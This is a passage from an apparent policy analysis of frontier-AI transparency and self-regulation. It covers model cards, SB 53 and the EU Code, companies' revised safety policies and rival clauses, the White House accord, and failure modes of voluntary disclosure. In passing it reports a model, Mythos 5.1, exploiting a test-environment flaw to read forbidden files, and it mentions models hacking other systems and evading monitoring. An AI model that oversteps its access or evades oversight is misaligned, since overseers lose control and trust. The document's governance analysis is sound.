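Charnock and colleagues would deal with this by giving the public summaries and sharing the sensitive details with regulators and trusted evaluators through secure channels, as is done with auditors in other industries. A company could tell a regulator immediately how a new internal model relates to its public ones, then publish the information after a short delay. It could also report its computing use in a form that shows the trend without the raw figures. They say a company can usually safely describe the methods it uses to shape a model's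 behaviour, but may need to keep the specific safeguards that catch violations confidential.

Confidential reporting to a regulator is a good answer to companies' worries about trade secrets. It does less to address their fear of embarrassment, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, because the regulator may still find their practices inadequate. They also cite a concern from METR that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

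Confidential reports also do not solve the verification problem. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later expose a false claim. That deterrent is weakest for a model that never leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues would like outside evaluators to do more of the checking, and point to METR's recent assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

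### What developers must publish or file

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's oversight. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, which can be part of a system card. The EU's Code of Practice relies more on confidential documents.

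| Document | What it must contain | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | How the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The public | Standing document, with a review at least once a year |
| SB 53 transparency report | Basic facts about the model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public | Before or at release |
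| SB 53 internal-use summary | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| EU Code model report | Risk assessments, safeguards, and how the developer has used the model and expects it to be used | The European AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
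| EU Code public summary | A shortened framework and model report, without sensitive details | The public | If and as far as it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |

SB 53 would probably have made Google's position in March 2025 harder to defend. The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party for use, with no general exception for models that a company calls experimental. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. But a developer does not have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally.

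Developers may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Charnock and colleagues write that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which information about internal deployments developers should disclose. For example, the Code requires signatories to describe how they use a model in developing or overseeing other models, but does not specify whether the description should be a sentence or a list of every task.

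### If developers cut back their cards

Regular readers would notice if a familiar section disappeared from a card. Mowshowitz goes through each new card in order and noted that Anthropic's description of its training had not changed meaningfully from earlier versions. Readers would find it harder to spot a missing result, because developers often have good reasons to retire a test. Anthropic called the result of its influence-campaign test inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum to be compared. A less honest developer could use the same explanation to drop a test that had started to give alarming results.

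A developer could also omit the results of a test it had never mentioned, or monitor less of its internal use and truthfully report fewer problems. Outsiders could expose an omission only if they knew what had been left out. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. If Anthropic had left this out of the card, the partner could have objected, provided its contract allowed it to. If the card had left out the agents launched without permission checks, nobody outside the company could have pointed out the omission.

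If a leading developer stopped publishing cards altogether, outsiders would know by its next launch. Customers could still test the released model, and AISI and METR could publish their own findings if they still had access and permission. Existing cards would soon be out of date. Anthropic released the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the September card (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

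The developer would still have to publish a transparency report under SB 53, but the law requires summaries and does not prescribe specific tests, so a few pages might be enough. The European AI Office would receive a fuller report on any model that a signatory of the Code sold in the EU. For a model kept inside the company, California's officials would receive only a summary of the risks, and the public would see a general framework that need not mention the model.

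## Voluntary commitments and companies' own safety policies

Voluntary commitments concern what a company will do next, while a model card describes what it has already built and tested. Governments rely on these commitments when they plan. If every leading developer has promised to stop once its models reach a certain level of danger, a government may see less need for its own rule.

Companies make these promises to governments, to one another and, in their published safety policies, to the public. Suppose Northlight, the hypothetical developer, has promised not to release a model with advanced hacking skills until outsiders have tested its safeguards. If it made the promise to a government, it cannot change the wording alone, but it can stop complying, and officials can do little except complain or treat the company less favourably. If it made the promise to other developers, they could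 expel it from their group, provided their agreement allows that. If the promise appears only in Northlight's own policy, the board can delete it and then release the model without breaking the policy.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. They were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

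In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a stricter promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety policy with thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it can change what it promised the two governments by revising its policy, without needing their permission.

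### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) assessed whether the 16 companies had kept the eight White House commitments. It scored what each company had published by the end of 2024 against 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. It did not use leaks or press reports, so a company's score depended entirely on its own disclosures.

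The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. The three indicators for that commitment covered cybersecurity, insider threat detection and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on all three, and the average implies that the other five earned a combined eight points out of a possible 15.

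A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had done what the indicator described. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies have a good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, because a description of the defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some zeros also went to companies that mostly do not develop models, for which the commitment made little sense.

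A point does not prove good conduct either, because it is based on the company's own documents. The scores also don't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies publish a progress report, for example after six months.

A newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), relies on the judgement of seven expert reviewers. In July 2026 they graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety policies alone, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades can't be compared with the earlier percentages,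 because the index covers different questions and extends far beyond the White House commitments. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and it keeps each reviewer's individual grades confidential.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. This is its most important finding, and it does not depend on the grades. Anyone can check it by comparing successive versions of a company's policy.

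### What the revisions changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the policy was in its ninth version by July 2026. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

That version also narrowed ASL-3, Anthropic's security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days after the change took effect, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing is suspicious, and outsiders cannot tell whether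 the launch influenced the analysis.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Under the policy at the time, crossing a threshold required specific safeguards, and Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not provide them.

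The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could replace a company's entire research staff, Anthropic recommends that any developer first make a strong argument that even thieves backed by a leading state could not use a stolen copy to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development and regular alignment tests.

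In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals against which it grades its progress. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments, but the company has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed an automated system for finding ways past its own biological-weapons filters almost three months early, on 6 October 2026. The rewrite replaced a rule about when Anthropic must stop with disclosures of its reasons for continuing, so outsiders depend more than before on the company's candour.

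Later versions strengthened some provisions and weakened others. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, the company stopped giving the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, citing the sensitivity of some information and its own growth.

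Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. If an employee reports a breach, the company investigates. It must tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but may decide whether to tell the public.

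Anthropic has admitted breaches before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged the risk minimal. In the same update, it extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but few outside regulators would let a company extend its own deadline after missing it.

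OpenAI made the main revision to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. The framework now tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI left persuasion, which the first version tracked, to other policies, and added reports on how well its safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute objects that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. Google DeepMind has extended its policy to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal deployment, but the institute found it unclear who could halt a release if executives wanted to go ahead.

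Both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and described its Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond the law. The division makes legal sense, but it puts the promises that governments could not have demanded in the documents companies are freest to change.

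### Clauses about rivals

All three companies have written their competitors into their policies, in different ways.

| Company | Situation | What the company may or will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own requirements, within limits |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | May not adopt some protections itself |
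| Anthropic | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Will match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

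OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public acknowledgement is valuable because governments would at least learn that OpenAI had weakened a promise.

The conditions still allow developers to weaken their safeguards considerably. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and three developers each had an 8. A fourth releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. If the first three all had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 4 and remain more protective than the fourth. Each would also have to judge that this added little to the overall risk, but could argue that the fourth developer had already created most of that risk.

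Anthropic's clauses instead describe when the company will hold back. They do not require a delay in what seems the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The two clauses that can require a delay apply only to models that meet Anthropic's definition of "highly capable", which means roughly that AI could replace all of the company's researchers or had doubled the pace of AI progress. Below that level, Anthropic can choose to pause, but no commitment tied to rivals requires it to.

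Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind similarly argues that some protections do society little good unless every company with comparable models adopts them.

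Critics accept that rivals matter but object to how the companies responded to them. The institute's reviewers complained that a "moving goalpost" had undermined safety policies across the industry. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was among those who responded to OpenAI's rival clause (Fortune, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought that withdrawing a promise openly was better than breaking it silently.

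A pause by one company might reduce the total risk very little, as the companies argue, but every company can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them stops. Unconditional promises also let governments predict what a company would do at a given threshold. That is much harder when a promise depends on competitors' safeguards, because governments would have to know about those safeguards too.

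The companies face the same difficulty. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. It promises to match its rivals' precautions only if it has strong evidence that they are taking them, so a rival could free Anthropic from that commitment by no longer publishing safety information, even if the rival's precautions stayed the same.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

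A company can delay a model even when no binding rule requires it to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to develop stronger protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei left open a longer delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

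This is good evidence that the loss of the old pause commitment did not end restraint at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the announcement, which came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost, especially if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

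The delay is also narrower than the pause in the old policy, which covered training as well as release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in general release. Such a pause does not in itself stop the company's engineers from using a model. Anthropic alone will decide when its protections are good enough. For now, holding a model back is mostly voluntary for developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to do so.

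### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The newest promises, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, are made both to a government and among companies. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

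*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that frontier developers should set up. They should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

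Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He also called it "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may be a considerable risk for companies that want government contracts, but it depends on who is president and what that president cares about.

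The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House announced those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting.

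These dates improve on the 2023 commitments because outsiders will soon be able to ask each company whom it has hired. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the auditor's work, since no deadline covers the completion of an audit and the accord has the auditor report to the company's own directors. The value of the audits also depends on how "independent" is defined. Anthropic's own policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and advises against any whose income depends entirely on working with companies like it. An auditor that hopes six AI companies will renew its contracts could fall into the second group.

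The accord may also benefit the companies by making a law look less urgent, as Maxwell and colleagues' model of self-regulation would predict. The Straits Times cites a poll from the same month in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so the accord could equally become the basis for legislation.

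The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta have joined the accord, but Microsoft has not, so neither text gives a government the same promise from every leading developer.

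### When self-regulation works

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. The main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes of practice on pollution, accidents and community relations. But for years members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that did badly.

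Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared changes in members' and non-members' pollution, using the reports of toxic releases that US law required from both groups. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its commitments.

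Companies that join such a programme may differ from those that stay out, so the comparison cannot show exactly what members would have done if they had not joined. But King and Lenox could measure the outcome. Nobody could yet run the same test on the White House accord. No law makes AI developers report comparable figures on outcomes such as how often their models evade monitoring, so Wang and colleagues had to score companies on what they said about themselves.

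Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Every couple of years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plants and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, who can see which of them is endangering the rest. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

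INPO's peer pressure has sometimes needed backing from the federal regulator, which can close plants. INPO spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, but the owner did not do enough until the regulator shut the plant in 1987, after operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning assessment of its management, and its top executives left. American plants became much more reliable during these years, but the regulator was also tightening its rules, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed.

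| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members of a trade association | Every US nuclear plant operator | Six companies |
| Who checks | Each company, for itself | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Who learns the result | Mainly the company | The operator, its peers, the insurer and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
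| What happens to a poor performer | Little | Peer pressure, higher premiums and possible action by the regulator | Nothing specified |

AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' reasons to watch each other. One disaster could lead to public anger and strict laws against all of them, and the accord's commitment to stop models hacking into other systems came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed such incidents. But American power companies in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their reactors. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one would learn commercially valuable information about the other.

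The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, keeps its inspection results confidential. Its inspections work partly because this confidentiality makes operators franker with the inspectors. A similar body for AI might make companies safer while telling outsiders almost nothing. Governments would need their own access to the findings, as the US nuclear regulator has.

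### If companies abandoned their promises

Outsiders would quickly notice if a company deleted a pledge from its published policy. Anthropic keeps old versions online with a list of changes, and critics compared the texts within days of the February rewrite. Outsiders would have far more trouble noticing if a company left a pledge in place but stopped following it. Anthropic says it will commission an outside check of its main procedures about once a year, so a lapse could go unreported for many months. Its employees would probably know sooner. The company has promised not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public, but that promise is in the same policy, and the board could change it.

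Developers' voluntary commitments mostly concern future conduct, so if companies dropped them, there might be no visible difference at first. The effect would become clear when a model reached a threshold at which a government had expected the developer to stop. The government would then have to decide within days whether it had the power to intervene, relying mostly on evidence from the developer.

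## How several instruments can fail at once

All four instruments depend on the goodwill of the same few companies, so they could fail together. When only one fails, a government can still rely on the others. If a company quietly drops a promise, for example, AISI may still have the company's model, and the model card may still describe its dangers.

### Common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers install spare equipment so that a reactor stays safe when one part breaks. A spare helps much less if a single fault can disable it along with the original. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* gives the example of two sensors that each detect high pressure. Either can break down on its own, but if both take their readings through the same opening and solids plug it, neither raises an alarm.

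Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They distinguish the root cause, or original fault, from the coupling factor, such as shared software, staff or location, that makes several parts vulnerable to it. In AI governance, the root cause might be fierce rivalry or a new chief executive. The coupling factor is that all four instruments need the same company's cooperation, which the same few executives can withdraw.

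In 1975 K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model, which is still perhaps the most common way to estimate how often several parts fail from a shared cause. Beta is the share of a part's failures that have such a cause.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much beta matters. Suppose each of the four instruments has a 10% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that 30% of each instrument's failures come from a cause that disables all four. That cause strikes in 30% of 10% of years, which is 3%. Writing *q* for each instrument's yearly chance of failure and *β* for beta:

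> chance that all four fail ≈ *β* × *q* + [(1 − *β*) × *q*]⁴

The second term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and here it adds only about 0.002%.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all four fail in a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| 1% | 0.11% | 900 years |
| 10% | 1% | 100 years |
| 30% | 3% | 33 years |

A fifth instrument with the same weakness would barely help, because it would cut the independent figure to once in 100,000 years but leave the 3% almost unchanged. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI. These institutes add expertise, but if they all need models from the same developers, they would all be stopped if those developers refused access. Several also use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing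 software, so a flaw in it could mislead them at the same time.

A beta of 30% would be very bad for machinery. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 assigns that figure only to equipment with the worst marks for separation, training and six other factors. The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives sensors a beta between 1% and 10%. Still, 30% is not obviously too high for AI governance, because engineers try to keep backup components separate, while nobody designed the four instruments to depend on different people.

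### What the model leaves out

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause makes every part fail, but in practice some parts often survive. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a Norwegian method that corrects for this. For a system that fails only if all four parts fail, the method multiplies the common-cause term by 0.3, a figure based on expert judgement. In the example, this lowers the 3% to 0.9%, which is still 90 times the independent figure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that American reactor studies now mostly use more detailed models than Fleming's.

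Nuclear engineers also have much better data. An international project has collected records of common-cause failures since 1994, while government testing of frontier models only began in 2023. No one has enough experience to estimate beta for AI governance, or even the 10% figure.

Another difference is how long a failure stays hidden. Engineers test standby equipment on a schedule. If they test it once a year, a hidden fault goes undetected for six months on average. A government has no equivalent test of whether a developer is telling it everything.

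Finally, unlike sensors, companies react to one another. One company's withdrawal can lead another to withdraw, and a public scandal can make all of them more careful. The model does not account for either response.

### How the instruments check one another

Each instrument also helps outsiders judge what they learn from the rest. Suppose Northlight, the hypothetical developer, reports in a model card that its model cannot break into a well-defended network. AISI can test that claim. If Northlight and AISI both miss a danger, an incident may expose it, as the Hugging Face breach exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls. Northlight's safety policy sets out what the company will do if the danger turns out to be real, which tests and incidents cannot show.

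If one cause removed several instruments, governments would lose both information and ways to check the information they still receive. Suppose the card understates the model's hacking skill. Testers have a 50% chance of noticing, and there is a separate 30% chance that an incident will reveal the error within a year, so there is a 35% chance that both checks miss it. Without the testers, that chance rises to 70%. If Northlight also conceals its incidents, the error will probably go unnoticed all year. Readers have less reason to believe the card each time a check is lost, even if its text stays the same.

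The other instruments depend on one another in similar ways. Without model cards, testers would know less about what a company claims and which versions it has built. Without incident reports, they would not learn which attacks to add to their tests. Without safety policies, a worrying test result would have no agreed consequence.

Independent researchers would also lose source material. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses publicly available evidence to analyse how companies respond to outside evaluations. That kind of study would be hard to repeat if companies stopped publishing their responses.

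The existing checks are weaker for some dangers than for others. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a particular network, but they have no comparable way to check a statement that the risk from misaligned behaviour is low. Losing several checks at once would therefore reduce scrutiny of hacking skills more than scrutiny of alignment, which is already weaker.

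### Chains of exits

One developer's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw. Engineers call this a cascading failure and usually treat it separately from a common-cause failure, because the first failure causes the second.

Suppose five developers, A to E, share information with governments. A will continue as long as at least one other developer does. B needs at least two others, C needs three, and D and E need four each. While all five share, every threshold is met. Then a new owner buys E and ends its sharing. Only three developers besides D still share, so D stops. That leaves C with two others, so C stops, followed by B and finally A. With these thresholds, all five would stop sharing no matter which developer stopped first.

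In a second group, the thresholds are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. If the developer with a threshold of 4 leaves, the other four stay, because each still has three others in the group and none needs more than two. If a different developer left first, at least three would remain.

An official who saw only that all five companies were cooperating could not tell these groups apart. A small difference in one company's resolve can also decide whether others leave too. If D in the first group needed only three other companies to cooperate instead of four, E could leave without anyone following.

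Real companies seldom publish their thresholds, although the clauses about rivals in AI safety policies come close. Companies probably care who leaves as well as how many do. A developer might ignore a distant competitor's exit but follow its closest rival.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banking provides a recent example of members leaving a voluntary group one after another. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched with UN backing in 2021, aimed to have banks cut the emissions linked to their loans. It had 144 members in October 2024, according to Argus Media. The next month, Donald Trump, who wanted more oil and gas production, won the US presidential election. Goldman Sachs left in December, and by early January five more of the largest American banks had followed.

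Canada's six largest banks then left the alliance, followed by banks in Europe (ESG Dive, 2025). The alliance dropped its requirement that members align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Portfolio Institutional's *NZBA calls it a day with the end of operations* (2025) reports that the change contributed to further exits, including that of the Dutch bank Triodos. The alliance announced its closure on 3 October 2025, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Ceases Operations* reports that members had voted to keep the alliance's guidance as a framework for banks.

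Most members never left, although the order of the exits looks like a chain reaction. Trade Treasury Payments counts 18 losses between October 2024 and July 2025. If no banks joined in the meantime, about 126 remained, or seven in eight. The American and Canadian banks made up 12 of the 18, so the early exits were concentrated among very large banks. Losing them seems to have mattered far more than the drop in membership. A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its activities shortly after BlackRock, its largest member, left in January 2025.

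The American exits could also have had a common cause, since all six banks left after the same election. The Canadian banks may have followed their American competitors or responded to the same politics, and the timing alone does not show which.

Frontier AI differs from this case in three ways. It has a handful of leading companies rather than 144, so a single exit would remove a much larger share of the information. The banks' exits were easy to count because they left a formal alliance, but an AI developer can remain in every agreement and share less. And the Trump administration opposed the banks' climate goals but wants to test AI models itself. American political pressure could therefore cut off other governments' access to information while developers continued to share it with Washington. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*,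 reported fears of that kind in Britain after Anthropic withheld a model from AISI.

### Twitter and the EU disinformation code

A company's new leaders can end its cooperation, as happened when Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. This code, which is separate from the EU's code for AI, was a voluntary agreement with online platforms. Signatories promised to report regularly on matters such as how much advertising revenue they had denied to people spreading disinformation (Cyprus Mail, *Twitter cannot hide from EU rules after exit from code*, 2023).

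Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut thousands of jobs. Platforms published their first reports under a strengthened version of the EU's disinformation code in February 2023. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023) describes Twitter's report as short of data, with no information on its commitments to support fact-checkers. Twitter was the only major platform that did not send a complete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). Twitter left the code in late May 2023.

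A new law, the Digital Services Act, was due to impose duties on Twitter that August, and Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, warned the company that it could run but not hide. The Commission opened an investigation in 2023 but did not fine the company, by then called X, until December 2025. One reason for the €120 million fine was that researchers could no longer independently access public data from the platform, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Brussels Times' *X appeals €120m EU fine over digital services breaches* (2026) reports that X has appealed. The fine was for breaking the law, so it does not show that the EU could have punished Twitter for leaving a voluntary code.

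No other major platform followed Twitter out of the code, but in January 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok reduced the measures they had signed up to by 31%. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* attributes the platforms' review to the code's coming conversion into part of the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission, signatories have faced independent annual audits since July 2025, so the companies apparently cut their commitments before they could be audited on them. This explanation, and the gap of about 20 months after Twitter's exit, make it doubtful that the reductions were "cascading withdrawals", as Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* calls them.

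Under its new terms, TikTok agreed to keep certain fact-checking commitments only if other signatories with similar services did the same. Democracy Reporting International expected TikTok to withdraw from those commitments if Meta did.

When signatories left the code, the public also lost less than it would have if every signatory had been keeping its promises. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examined the platforms' first reports and found that the companies had only partly met their reporting obligations. *Accountability in name only* (2026) surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that they had little insight into how their work influenced platforms' decisions.

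The main difference from frontier AI is how much outsiders can see without the company's cooperation. After Twitter left the code, anyone could still read its public posts, though studying them in bulk became harder. If an AI developer stops disclosing what it does with an internal model, outsiders have nothing comparable to look at. Twitter was also only one of several large platforms, while a single AI developer may have the most capable model in the world.

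### If rivalry led every developer to share less

Suppose that Northlight pulls well ahead of its competitors in early 2027. Each company privately decides to share less, because Northlight fears that anything it publishes will help the others catch up, and the others fear that anything they publish will help Northlight.

After a day, outsiders would probably have noticed nothing. The companies' safety policies would still be online and their latest model cards would still be fairly recent. A tester might get a message postponing access to the next model, but that could happen for many ordinary reasons.

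After a quarter, most of the companies would probably have launched something. AISI would know that it had received fewer versions or less time, and regular readers of the cards would see thinner sections. Each company could explain its own changes, and they would look normal because its rivals were making similar ones. California's officials would have received new summaries of internal risks, but no fuller ones from other companies for comparison.

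After a year, officials would be relying on detailed descriptions of models that the companies had replaced several times. The number of reported incidents might have fallen, but nobody outside the companies could be sure why. Some commitments, such as Anthropic's conditional promise to match its rivals' precautions, might have lapsed without anyone withdrawing them.

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish common causes of failure that are sudden shocks from those that build up over time, such as rising heat or humidity. Rivalry would build up gradually, giving governments more time to respond but no obvious moment to do so.

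### If new leaders ended disclosure at one company

Now suppose instead that Northlight's board replaces its chief executive with someone who thinks outside scrutiny is a waste of time.

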